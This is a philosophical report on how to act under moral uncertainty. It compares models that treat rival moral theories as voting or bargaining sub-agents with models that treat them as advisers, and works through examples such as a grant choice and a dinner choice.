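# Acting under moral uncertainty: rival moral theories as sub-agents or as advisers

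## The problem and the two ways of modelling it

Moral uncertainty is not knowing which moral theory or moral claim is correct, as distinct from not knowing facts, such as whether a drug will work. A doctor is morally uncertain if she knows exactly what a drug would do for a human patient and for a chimpanzee, but not how much the chimpanzee's recovery matters. The philosophical question is what she should do when she has to act before she has found the answer. Some accounts treat the rival moral theories as if they were parties inside her, each with its own votes, bargaining power or money. Others treat them as advisers whose reports she weighs.

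Catholic theologians from the sixteenth century to the eighteenth debated the closely related question of what to do when the Church Fathers disagreed. Secular philosophers began to study moral uncertainty seriously only towards the end of the twentieth century. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) counted only one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with the subject at length.

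In their opening case, Alice has £20. She could eat out, or she could pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows everything relevant about what the £20 would do in either case, she may not know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that one can be highly confident in some moral beliefs, such as that killing an innocent adult is, other things being equal, wrong. On contested questions, they argue for more doubt because equally thoughtful people disagree and because people tend to be too sure of their beliefs in general. In the studies they cite, people who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can run the same check on moral beliefs, but it would be odd if ethics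 were the exception. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, adds that many societies once accepted slavery and infant exposure, and that our own descendants will probably find some of our convictions just as perverse, though we can't guess which.

### The grant example

What follows relies mainly on two quantities, credence and choiceworthiness. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a theory, from 0 to 1, and a person's credences sum to 1 over all the theories she considers. It differs from a chance, because a moral theory that is true is presumably true necessarily. Likewise, the 1000th digit of π is either necessarily a 7 or necessarily not a 7. MacAskill and colleagues observe that someone who has not worked the digit out should still have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. An option's *choiceworthiness* according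 to a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. It can be expressed as a number only if the theory allows this.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives an example that illustrates both quantities. Abdullah runs a philanthropic grant programme. One applicant proposes unconditional cash transfers to poor communities, another a leafleting campaign for veganism, and a third the local eradication of an infectious disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals. Abdullah is sure that some form of utilitarianism is right, so he wants to fund the grant that produces the most welfare, but he is unsure whether the welfare of all sentient creatures counts or only that of humans. The original example has a fourth application and does not specify the credences; this report adds the values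 of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Proposal | All-species utilitarianism (credence 0.7) | Humans-only utilitarianism (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leafleting | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |

The meaning of the numbers depends on the kind of theory. Some theories only rank options. Any set of numbers in the right order represents such a theory equally well, so CW can be replaced by f(CW) for any strictly increasing function f, and the gaps between the numbers carry no information. Other theories measure options on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. For these theories, CW can be replaced only by k·CW + c, with k greater than 0. For example, one could rewrite the all-species column as 0, 100 and 50 by multiplying by 10 and subtracting 100. This would lose no information, because eradication would still lie exactly halfway between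 the other two options.

If Abdullah had only rankings, he would see two lists in exactly opposite order, with eradication in the middle of each. With the measured version, he can also see how far apart the proposals are. On humans-only utilitarianism, eradication lies nine-tenths of the way from the worst proposal to the best, so choosing it over cash transfers gives up very little.

Neither kind of theory alone justifies comparing the columns. The claim that 10 points of all-species value equal 10 points of humans-only value is an *intertheoretic comparison*, and philosophers dispute whether such comparisons ever have a basis. The table puts the figures side by side without settling that dispute.

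### Whether the uncertainty matters at all

A third term, *appropriate*, describes what it makes sense to do given one's credences in moral theories, whichever theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues call one option more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same options and beliefs would prefer it. To show why a separate word is needed, they use the example of a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman, Anne, and a chimpanzee, Charlotte. Giving Anne the whole vial would bring her to a welfare level of 50, while giving it all to Charlotte would bring her to 100. Splitting it would bring each of them to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it doesn't count at all.

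Splitting the vial is then slightly wrong on both views, since on each some other choice is a little better. It still looks like the sensible choice, because giving the whole vial to either patient has an even chance of being gravely wrong. If "ought" had only one sense, Susan could not conclude that she ought to split the drug without contradicting both theories she takes seriously.

Some philosophers resist this step. Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson hold that what Susan ought to do depends on the true moral theory, whatever her credences. Tarsney discusses this position as normative externalism. In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden develops the case by asking why we wanted an "ought" that allows for factual ignorance. If you give a friend rat poison that you justifiably took for painkillers, the truth was out of your reach, you needed guidance you could use, and your ignorance excuses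 you. Hedden doubts that any of this carries over to moral ignorance. Fundamental moral truths may be knowable in principle by reflection alone. Wanting guidance on how to hedge between moral theories seems to him a fetish for rightness as such, whereas a good person cares about things like honesty or the welfare of friends. It is also controversial whether moral ignorance excuses. Harman gives the example of a protester who sincerely thinks it right to yell at women outside an abortion clinic but seems blameworthy anyway. Hedden offers his conclusion tentatively.

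The main reply treats the question as one about rationality rather than morality. On the view Tarsney defends, what it is rational to do depends on what one believes about the worth of one's options, so even false moral beliefs bear on rational choice. MacAskill and colleagues answer the charge of fetishism by saying that a conscientious person cares both about the people affected and about not doing wrong, and would be lacking something if she cared about only one of these. In their simplest and most persuasive case, Jane would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally. She is inclined to think that animal welfare has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto is better if animals matter and no worse if they don't, so ordering the foie gras seems a mistake even if animals turn out not to matter. Hedden can explain what is wrong with someone who does what she is *certain* is worse,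 because she either acts wrongly or holds a moral belief she ought not to hold. That explanation applies to Jane only if her doubt is itself a fault. A reader who finds that too harsh has reason to accept an "ought" that depends on moral credences, though the externalist can still say that this is an "ought" of rationality and that the moral "ought" is separate.

### Sub-agents and advisers

Those who accept the question disagree about the role of the theories in answering it. They differ on whether to model a theory as an agent that acts or an adviser that only reports, whether its weight represents what it is entitled to or how reliable it is, and who makes the final choice.

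In a *sub-agent model*, each theory acts as an agent, its weight sets how much influence it is entitled to, and the choice results from how the theories interact. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe moral uncertainty as a conflict between internal parts of an agent who can only act as a whole, and they turn to bargaining theory to resolve it. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine an internal parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, divides the person's resources among agents for the theories in proportion to credence and lets them bargain. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give each theory a representative in the person's deliberation, who adjusts her recommendation to what the other representatives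 prefer.

The talk of sub-agents is metaphorical, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say explicitly about the bargaining. A moral theory is a set of claims and has no desires. Someone who uses a sub-agent model works out what loyal representatives of the theories would settle on, and then does that.

In an *adviser model*, the theories, or the people who hold them, report how good each option is. A single judge decides how far to trust each report and chooses an option in light of them all, without any bargaining. The standard example is maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which picks the option with the highest sum of choiceworthiness across theories, weighted by the credence in each theory.

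The two models use credences differently. Abdullah gives humans-only utilitarianism a credence of 0.3. In a sub-agent model, that credence entitles the theory to some influence over the decision, whether three seats in ten, a certain bargaining strength or thirty per cent of the budget. In an adviser model, it only records how likely Abdullah thinks the humans-only figures are to be right, so he can fund exactly what all-species utilitarianism favours without denying the humans-only theory anything it is owed. Those who favour sub-agents have to explain why a credence of 0.3 in a theory should entitle it to anything, while those who favour advisers have to explain how one judge can put reports in different units on a single scale, or how she can decide without doing so.

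This report uses "sub-agent" and "adviser" to organise the literature, but philosophers in the field do not use them as a standard pair. "Internal" and "external" are not settled names for the two models either, although several writers speak of an internal parliament or internal bargaining. "External" is more likely to mislead, because in "normative externalism" it means that what one ought to do depends on moral facts outside one's own beliefs. Externalists of that kind, such as Harman and Weatherson, do not particularly favour outside advisers and would reject the question that both models try to answer.

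### The two simplest rules

Newberry and Ord set out two rules that need only the agent's credences and a list of what each theory permits. Under *My Favourite Theory*, an option is appropriate if and only if the theory in which the agent has the highest credence permits it. Under *My Favourite Option*, an option is appropriate if and only if it is among those the agent thinks most likely to be permissible.

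Under both rules, Abdullah should give his money to vegan leafleting. Leafleting is the best option according to all-species utilitarianism, his favourite theory. It is also the option most likely to be permissible. A utilitarian theory permits only the best option, so leafleting has a 0.7 probability of being permissible, cash transfers have 0.3, and eradication has zero because it is best on neither theory.

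With more theories, the rules can recommend different options. Newberry and Ord describe Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has credence 0.4 in a view that counts only human welfare and permits only the pork pie. She has credence 0.3 in a view that also counts the welfare of vertebrates and permits only linguine with clams, and 0.1 in a view that counts the welfare of all animals and permits only lentil curry. Her remaining 0.2 is in a view that flatly prohibits pork and permits both the linguine and the curry. Kira should order the pork pie according to My Favourite Theory, but the linguine, which is permissible with probability 0.5, according to My Favourite Option.

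Each rule fits both models. My Favourite Theory could describe a parliament in which the largest party governs without restraint, or a judge who listens only to her most trusted adviser. My Favourite Option could describe a parliament in which delegates approve every option their theory permits and the most approved option wins, or a judge who chooses the option most likely to be right. Newberry and Ord point out more generally that existing approaches correspond to parliaments with different rules. The two models differ only when a rule uses more information than these two rules do.

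Both rules are easy to apply, and neither requires intertheoretic comparisons. But the verdict of My Favourite Theory depends on how one counts theories. In Newberry and Ord's illustration, a person has 90% credence that some form of utilitarianism is true and 10% credence in ethical egoism, the view that one ought to do whatever is best for oneself. If she divides the 90% evenly among ten varieties of utilitarianism, each has 9%, so egoism becomes her favourite theory, and the rule can require an act that she is 90% sure is wrong.

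The same problem arises in the grant example. Suppose Abdullah realises that all-species utilitarianism comes in three versions, which differ slightly over how much insects matter but all put leafleting first. He divides his 0.7 credence equally among them, so each gets about 0.23. Humans-only utilitarianism, still at 0.3, is now his favourite theory, and following it means giving the grant to cash transfers, although he is as confident as before that animals count. My Favourite Option still selects leafleting, because it adds up his credence in all the theories that put an option first, however many there are.

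Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend My Favourite Theory, propose counting two theories as versions of one theory if and only if the agent is certain that she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. This removes the arbitrariness, but MacAskill and colleagues reply that it divides theories so finely that real people would have very little credence in any one of them. They describe Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off, but is unsure of the exact weights. She has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of it, which all give the same advice in the case before her, and 2% in utilitarianism, which forbids what they require. My Favourite Theory then implies that she should follow utilitarianism, and this result is a more serious problem than the arbitrariness the principle was meant to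 avoid.

My Favourite Option avoids this objection, but like My Favourite Theory it ignores stakes, which is a deeper fault. MacAskill and colleagues describe an agent with 51% credence in a theory on which one option is permissible and the other slightly wrong, and 49% credence in a theory on which the first option is gravely wrong and the other permissible. Both rules favour the first option because of a two-point difference in credence, despite the risk of a grave wrong. In Susan's case, they rule out splitting the vial. In Abdullah's case, they could never select disease eradication, whatever his credences, because it is not the best option on either theory.

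Defenders of My Favourite Theory can answer that talk of higher and lower stakes presupposes comparisons across theories, which they say are impossible. But this answer does not justify ignoring the size of differences within a single theory, as both rules do. If leafleting scored −1,000 instead of 0 on humans-only utilitarianism, with the rest of the grant table unchanged, the step down from cash transfers to eradication would shrink from a tenth of the distance between best and worst on that theory to about a thousandth. Seeing this requires no comparison across theories, yet both rules would still choose leafleting. To respond to such a change, a rule has to take the size of the differences into account. MEC does this by having one judge weigh them, and the moral parliament may do it by letting delegates trade votes and settle on compromises.

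## Theories as delegates who vote

The oldest sub-agent model is a parliament. Bostrom (2009) introduced it in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* with a puzzle about total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by happiness per person. An action might add 5 units to the total but take 2 off the average, for instance by creating someone who is happy but less happy than the people already alive. If a person gives the total view a probability of X%, for which values of X should she do it? Bostrom found it hard to see how a single calculation could combine even these two theories, and harder still with theories that do not tell people to maximise anything.

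Bostrom suggested imagining that each theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what they decide. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism would live mostly for herself. But the utilitarian delegates could give up their influence over most issues in return for what they want most, so she might donate part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival. Bostrom called the model a kind of metaphor that seemed roughly right and admitted that it left a good deal open.

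Newberry and Ord date the idea to 2006 and say that Bostrom developed it with Ord, but nobody set it down formally until their 2021 report. In the meantime, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, invited readers to work out the details together. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, complained that Bostrom had not specified the bargaining or voting procedures.

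### How the parliament decides

In the simplest version, a theory gets one seat in a parliament of 100 for each percentage point of credence. Abdullah would have 70 delegates for all-species utilitarianism and 30 for humans-only utilitarianism. If a person's credences include fractions of a percent, she can imagine a bigger parliament with seats divided in the same proportions.

This arrangement avoids two difficulties. We don't have to decide how many theories there are, because delegates vote the same way however we group them into parties. We also don't have to convert one theory's units into another's. A theory's power depends only on its credence, so it gains no seats by treating the stakes as enormous. Newberry and Ord hope to avoid fanaticism this way.

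The voting rule still matters, because under ordinary plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins, a theory with more than half the seats can decide every motion. Newberry and Ord therefore prefer *proportional chances voting*. The delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes on different motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option on each motion. A lottery picks the winner, and each option's chance equals its share of the votes, so an option with 30 of 100 votes has a 30% chance of winning.

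The lottery resembles what voting theorists call random dictator, where one voter picked by chance gets her way. Newberry and Ord think that name is misleading for their version, because a delegate may have cast the deciding vote for a compromise.

The rule is attractive because every vote shifts the odds, which gives even a large majority a reason to offer concessions in exchange for a small minority's votes. An example from Greaves shows how much delegates can gain by bargaining. An agent is evenly split between utilitarianism and a common-sense morality on which killing is much worse than letting die. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to the local needy or to efforts that reduce risks to humanity's survival. The utilitarian delegates care a great deal about the donation and only slightly about the killing, while the common-sense delegates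 have the opposite priorities.

On Greaves's figures, killing the one and donating to risk reduction scores +10 on utilitarianism and −10 on common sense, while letting the two die and donating locally scores −10 on utilitarianism and +10 on common sense. If each delegate votes for her own favourite, the lottery has an expected score of 0 on both theories. If each delegate gives way on the issue that matters less to her theory, the agent lets the two die and donates to risk reduction, which scores +9 on both. The stakes affect the outcome here without anyone comparing them across theories, because each delegate only compares the two issues by her own theory's standards.

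The effect disappears without the second issue. Greaves also considers someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, but has 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. With one motion and two options, the delegates have nothing to trade, so 90 vote for meat and 10 against. The stakes affect the outcome only when there is more than one issue to settle or a compromise available, which limits the claim that the parliament improves on My Favourite Option.

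With a lottery, there is also a risk that if one delegate in a hundred supports something the other ninety-nine find appalling, the agent will have to do it 1% of the time. Newberry and Ord respond with a modification that Bostrom had described in 2009. The delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will settle the matter, but the option with the most votes wins. Bostrom thought that believing in the lottery would stop a majority from behaving as if it had absolute power, while the agent would avoid the risk of actually choosing at random.

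### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord test the procedure on Kira's choice of dinner. Her parliament has 40 delegates for human welfare, 30 for the welfare of vertebrates, 10 for the welfare of all animals and 20 for the view that flatly prohibits pork. The two simplest rules lead her to the pork pie or the linguine, but Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the lentil curry, though few delegates rank it first.

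They reason from what each group wants to avoid. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pork pie, and the ten animal-welfare delegates object just as strongly to the linguine because of the clams. Nobody strongly objects to the curry. As long as the delegates expect a lottery, each group has a reason to bargain votes away from the dish it opposes, so votes should shift towards the curry.

This is plausible only if the delegates also vote on matters other than dinner. Kira would enjoy the linguine more than the curry, so the human-welfare delegates and the vertebrate-welfare delegates, who give clams no moral weight, both prefer it. Linguine therefore has 70 delegates for it over curry, 10 against and 20 who find both acceptable. The ten animal-welfare delegates are already voting for curry and have nothing else to offer the other delegates. If dinner is the only vote, linguine seems the more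 natural compromise.

Curry becomes likely once delegates can trade votes across motions. The human-welfare delegates would lose only a little of Kira's pleasure by giving up the pie, so they should readily trade their votes for support on something that matters more to them. Newberry and Ord allow such trades, and they claim only that curry is the most plausible result, since the example contains no numbers. But relying on these trades means that Kira can't work out what to eat without some idea of what else her parliament has to decide.

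### The grant

If Abdullah's delegates reach no deal, 70 vote for vegan leafleting and 30 for cash transfers. The lottery then has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17 on all-species utilitarianism and 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 on humans-only utilitarianism. In this kind of lottery, an option's probability is the agent's credence that it is best. Greaves uses such a lottery as the *disagreement point*, the outcome that is assumed to follow if the theories reach no deal.

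Disease eradication scores 15 on all-species utilitarianism and 9 on humans-only utilitarianism. The humans-only delegates would welcome it, but the all-species delegates would not agree to give it all the votes, because they can expect 17 without a deal. They might accept a split vote. If a share p of the votes goes to leafleting and the rest to eradication, the expected value is 15 + 5p on all-species utilitarianism and 9(1 − p) on humans-only utilitarianism. The first is at least 17 when p is at least 0.4. The second is at least 3, which is what the humans-only delegates can expect without a deal, when p is at most two-thirds. Any lottery with p between 0.4 and two-thirds therefore leaves neither theory worse off than no deal.

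The delegates have room for agreement because trading votes can help one side without hurting the other. Suppose one humans-only delegate moves her vote from cash transfers to eradication, and in return one all-species delegate moves hers from leafleting to eradication. On all-species utilitarianism the two changes cancel out. On humans-only utilitarianism the first loses 0.01 of a point and the second gains 0.09. After thirty such swaps there are 40 votes for leafleting and 60 for eradication. The expected value stays at 17 on all-species utilitarianism and rises to 5.4 on humans-only utilitarianism, so the humans-only side gets the whole gain. At the other extreme, all thirty humans-only delegates switch to eradication and only four all-species delegates join them. The expected values are then 18.3 on all-species utilitarianism and 3.06 on humans-only utilitarianism, so nearly the whole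 gain goes to the all-species side.

None of this requires an intertheoretic comparison. If Abdullah multiplied every humans-only figure by a thousand, the limits of 0.4 and two-thirds would not change, because each delegate judges a deal only by the figures in her own column.

The procedure does not say which deal within the range the delegates will strike, however, and the final twist makes this gap serious:

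| Votes cast | Expected value, all-species | Expected value, humans-only | Option with the most votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 leafleting, 30 cash (no deal) | 17 | 3 | Leafleting |
| 66 leafleting, 34 eradication | 18.3 | 3.06 | Leafleting |
| 51 leafleting, 49 eradication | 17.55 | 4.41 | Leafleting |
| 49 leafleting, 51 eradication | 17.45 | 4.59 | Eradication |
| 40 leafleting, 60 eradication | 17 | 5.4 | Eradication |

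The delegates see the third and fourth rows as almost the same deal because they believe that a lottery will follow, but the two rows are completely different for the recipients of the grant. The sharp threshold at 50% that Bostrom wanted to remove from the bargaining reappears in the result.

### Whether the delegates may be deceived

Newberry and Ord know that the twist depends on a deception, which they say delegates in a real parliament would eventually see through. Because the moral parliament is imaginary, they think one may stipulate that its delegates never find out. They would also stipulate that delegates don't misstate their preferences for tactical advantage, which most voting systems encourage. This approach has some merit, since nobody is wronged when Abdullah imagines a hundred people with a false belief, and characters in thought experiments are often ignorant of something.

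But the stipulation only keeps the delegates from discovering the truth. It does not explain why Abdullah should be guided by what they agree to in ignorance of it. A bargain normally has some authority over the parties because each does at least as well with it as without it. In the grant example, the twist removes that justification, because whichever deal the delegates strike, one side gets less than the deal led it to expect. If leafleting wins, humans-only utilitarianism gets 0, when its delegates could have expected 3 from the lottery without any deal. If eradication wins, all-species utilitarianism gets 15 instead of at least 17.

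One could instead compare the result with honest plurality voting, where the 70 all-species delegates have no reason to negotiate over this grant because they can fund leafleting on their own. By that comparison, any move towards eradication comes entirely from their false belief.

A defender could reply that it is enough for the procedure to tend to find sensible compromises, and eradication does look like one for Abdullah. But then the justification comes from our independent judgement about which compromises are sensible, and the parliament is a device for finding them. That is roughly how Bostrom treated it when he called it a metaphor. Someone who wants to use the parliament to explain *why* an option is appropriate would do better to actually decide by lottery and accept that the agent must sometimes choose at random.

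Newberry and Ord's voting rule also causes a problem for their other argument about compromise. They observe that MEC tends to favour extreme options over middling ones. Suppose Abdullah's only options were leafleting (20, 0), cash transfers (10, 10) and a proposal that scored (14, 4). On a graph with one theory on each axis, the proposal lies below the line joining the other two, so MEC could never rank it first, whatever the credences or the exchange rate between the theories. They say a parliament could. But delegates who expect a lottery could split their votes equally between leafleting and cash transfers, for an expected (15, 5), which is better on both theories. The same holds for every option below the line. Delegates who judge lotteries by expected value therefore have no reason to choose the kind of compromise that is supposed to distinguish the parliament from MEC.

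### No model parliament to copy

One could respond by changing the rules, but as Newberry and Ord themselves point out, political theory offers no agreed design for a parliament. MEC can draw support from expected utility theory, which most philosophers accept as the standard account of choice under factual uncertainty. Real parliaments, by contrast, differ in almost every respect, and impossibility theorems show that every voting method has at least one important theoretical defect. Some versions of the moral parliament can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in separate votes. Newberry and Ord concede that specifying the parliament completely might be roughly as hard as solving the problem of ideal government, but they regard this as a challenge, not a refutation.

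The agenda is as unsettled as the voting rule. Kira could convene her parliament for one meal, for her dinners in general, or just once to cover every choice she will ever make. A wider agenda gives the delegates more to trade but makes it harder for her to guess what they would decide. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and holding a session whenever the moral stakes are more than trivial and the options are fairly clear. They also think people would find it easier in practice to imagine a debate than to calculate expected choiceworthiness, and that imagining one might bring people closer to the ideal answer even if MEC were the correct theory.

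That may be true of someone who wants a vivid way to remember the views she is inclined to neglect, but it is less convincing as an argument for a rule. Abdullah's 70 and 30 delegates produce leafleting under honest plurality voting, a lottery under proportional chances voting, and either leafleting or eradication under the version with the twist. If he has to choose a parliament before he can learn its decision, and has no independent standard for judging which is best, he may well choose the one whose answer he already likes.

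### Theories that only rank

Bargaining over shares of the vote also assumes that delegates can compare lotteries. Suppose humans-only utilitarianism only ranked Abdullah's options, with cash transfers first, eradication second and leafleting last. Its delegates could not then say whether a 60% chance of eradication is better than a 30% chance of cash transfers, with leafleting as the alternative in both cases, because that depends on how close eradication is in value to cash transfers.

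Some moral theories may be like this. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's as an example. In Kant's theory, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask whether the first gap is bigger than the second. A utilitarian can give such questions a meaning through her attitude to risk. If she is indifferent between surely saving one person and a 50% chance of saving two others, then she ranks saving the two twice as far above saving nobody as saving the one. The method works only for theories whose judgements about risky options fit the axioms of expected utility theory, and theories that stay close to common-sense intuition may not.

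MacAskill's answer, which he develops with Bykvist and Ord in their book, is to borrow from voting theory, which studies how to combine many people's rankings when nobody knows how strongly each voter feels. The same methods can combine the rankings of moral theories, with each theory's vote weighted by the agent's credence in it. There is no negotiation, and MacAskill and colleagues point out that the agent can ignore tactical voting because the rankings come directly from the theories. Although the method comes from elections, it fits the adviser model better than the sub-agent model, because a single judge collects the rankings and adds them up.

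The example of a judge, Julia, shows why counting first places isn't enough. Julia is confident that the defendant in a murder trial is innocent, but if she acquits him today, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. A retrial would probably clear him later with much less danger. She has 35% credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks conviction first, then the retrial, then acquittal. She has 34% in a common-sense view that ranks the retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction, and 31% in a deontological view that ranks acquittal first, then the retrial, then conviction. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she should convict. Yet the retrial is almost as likely as conviction to be the best option, and Julia is certain that it is at least second best.

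Voting theorists prefer the *Condorcet methods*, which elect any option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. These methods get Julia's case right, since the retrial beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31. MacAskill and colleagues reject them because becoming more confident in a theory can lead an agent to choose an option that the theory ranks lower. In their example, a commander, Jane, can choose among four ways of getting aid through enemy territory and has credence in five moral theories. The Simpson–Kramer method, a Condorcet method that picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, selects arming her soldiers heavily. Jane then hears new arguments for a theory on which killing enemy civilians and engineers is seriously wrong, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 1/4. The method now selects bombing an ammunition factory and killing ten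 engineers, which that theory ranks below arming the soldiers. A proof from voting theory shows that every Condorcet method can go wrong in this way.

They therefore favour the *Borda rule*. With three options, an option gets 2 points from a theory that ranks it first, 1 point for second place and 0 for third. The judge multiplies the points by her credence in each theory and adds them up. (The book's own score is the number of options ranked below minus the number ranked above, which gives the same order.) Julia's retrial gets 1.34 points, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70. In the grant example the scores are:

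| Proposal | Points from all-species (× 0.7) | Points from humans-only (× 0.3) | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan leafleting | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Disease eradication | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Cash transfers | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |

Leafleting wins under the Borda rule, as it does under the simplest rules. Unlike those rules, the Borda rule can choose a compromise that no theory ranks first, but the 40-point gap between Abdullah's credences is too large for second-place rankings to make up.

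Tarsney's first objection is that the rule adds information that ranking-only theories lack. It counts a step from first to second place exactly as much as a step from second to third, which he thinks is arbitrary unless there are hidden quantities behind the ranking. This is awkward for MacAskill, who had himself objected in *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) that forcing such theories into numerical form fails to take one's credence in them seriously.

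MacAskill and colleagues' explanation of the rule suggests a reply. They describe a tournament in which every option is compared with every other, and an option's score is the sum of its margins of victory and defeat. Leafleting beats each of its two rivals by 70 to 30, a margin of 0.4, so its total is 0.8. These numbers measure credence, and nobody has said how much better one grant is than another on either theory. I think this answers the charge of hidden quantities, but it doesn't show why a judge should add the margins instead of, say, looking only at the worst one.

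Tarsney's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the Borda score depends on how many options there are, and one can nearly always describe the options more finely. Suppose Abdullah receives two further applications for disease eradication, each slightly worse than the original on both theories. With five options, the points run from 4 to 0. Leafleting now scores 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, while the original eradication proposal is second on both lists and scores 3. Under the Borda rule, he should switch from leafleting to eradication because of two applications he would never fund. In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, Nehring (2018) likewise finds the Borda rule implausibly sensitive to inferior options and near-copies in elections.

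MacAskill's remedy is to give each option a weight, so that splitting an option into finer descriptions does not increase its total weight. If the three versions of eradication share the weight of one option, leafleting leads again on the book's below-minus-above score, by 0.8 to about 0.67. Tarsney doubts that any natural way of assigning the weights would keep the verdict from depending on morally irrelevant facts, such as, perhaps, how many districts an eradication campaign could start in.

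Tarsney prefers a Condorcet method, the *uncovered set*, which discards only options that a rival defeats in an especially strong sense and so may leave more than one. He argues that it mostly avoids the problem about changes of mind. It also helps in Abdullah's case, where adding versions of eradication makes no difference because leafleting beats each of them by 70 to 30. Tarsney seems to have the stronger argument, at least on the problem of near-copies.

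Neither method suits a person whose theories are of different kinds. Both of Abdullah's theories measure their options, and a rule that uses only rankings ignores how close eradication comes to cash transfers on humans-only utilitarianism. Tarsney argues in *Vive la Différence?* that theories vary far more than the contrast between ranking and measuring suggests. A theory might allow infinite values, measure options on several dimensions, or merely sort them into permissible and impermissible, as Kira's prohibition on pork does.

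One could supply numbers where a theory has none, strip every theory down to the little they all share, or combine similar theories first and then combine the results. Tarsney finds serious drawbacks in all three and tentatively defends the last as the least bad.

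## Theories as bargainers

The parliament's voting rules didn't narrow Abdullah's possible deals to one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace voting with bargaining theory, the part of economics that studies how parties divide a gain they can get only by cooperating, and its standard formula picks a single deal.

### The formula

In their model, the players are the moral theories in which the agent has some credence. For theory i, pᵢ is that credence and uᵢ is the choiceworthiness of an option according to the theory. The options include every lottery over the basic ones, so Abdullah can give leafleting any probability he likes, and each theory ranks lotteries by expected value. Finally, dᵢ is the value of the disagreement point according to theory i. An option is a contender only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point on every theory. The appropriate option is the contender that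 maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

Economists call this the *asymmetric Nash bargaining solution*. Each bracket is one theory's gain from having a deal. John Nash's original 1950 version has no exponents, so all parties count equally. Kaczmarek and colleagues show why multiplying gains favours an even division: gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of 12, although both pairs add up to 8. The exponents shift the division towards the theories in which the agent has more credence.

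The formula needs no intertheoretic comparisons. If Abdullah multiplied every humans-only figure by ten, the product for every option would grow by the same factor, 10^0.3, so their ranking would not change. If he added 50 to every figure, the 50 would appear in both uᵢ and dᵢ and cancel out.

Splitting a theory into copies doesn't change the result either, because x^a × x^b = x^(a+b). Suppose Abdullah divides his 0.7 credence in all-species utilitarianism equally among three identical copies. Each copy contributes the same gain raised to the power 0.7/3, and the three factors multiply to give the original factor. Under My Favourite Theory, a similar division took the grant away from leafleting. The version without exponents is also sensitive to division, though less so. With the no-deal lottery from the parliament as the disagreement point, it would give leafleting a 53% chance before the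 division and 60% after it, because all-species utilitarianism would count as three parties instead of one.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) also uses probability weights, in a model where each bargainer may be of several types. There too, splitting one type into two identical types changes nothing as long as their combined probability stays the same. But a more probable type in that model can be expected to occupy more universes, so fairness gives some reason to weight it more heavily. That reason doesn't carry over to moral uncertainty, because a credence of 0.7 in all-species utilitarianism doesn't mean that there are more all-species utilitarians to treat fairly. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, calls the choice of the asymmetric version undermotivated.

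The version without exponents has a well-known justification. Nash proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Rescaling a party's figures doesn't change the result.
- No available alternative is a Pareto improvement on the result, meaning better for at least one party and worse for none.
- Parties in identical positions get identical results.
- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.

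Unequal credences require giving up the equal treatment in the third condition, though Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that economists have also derived the asymmetric rule from a separate set of conditions. The fourth condition is more controversial. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested that a party whose best possible outcome improves might reasonably aspire to more, even if the parties don't settle on that outcome. Some rival solutions drop the condition for this reason, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't explore them.

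### What happens without a deal

When a union and an employer negotiate, there is usually a fact about what will happen if the talks fail, such as a strike. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no such fact about them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three kinds of disagreement point, meaning the outcome assumed if bargaining fails.

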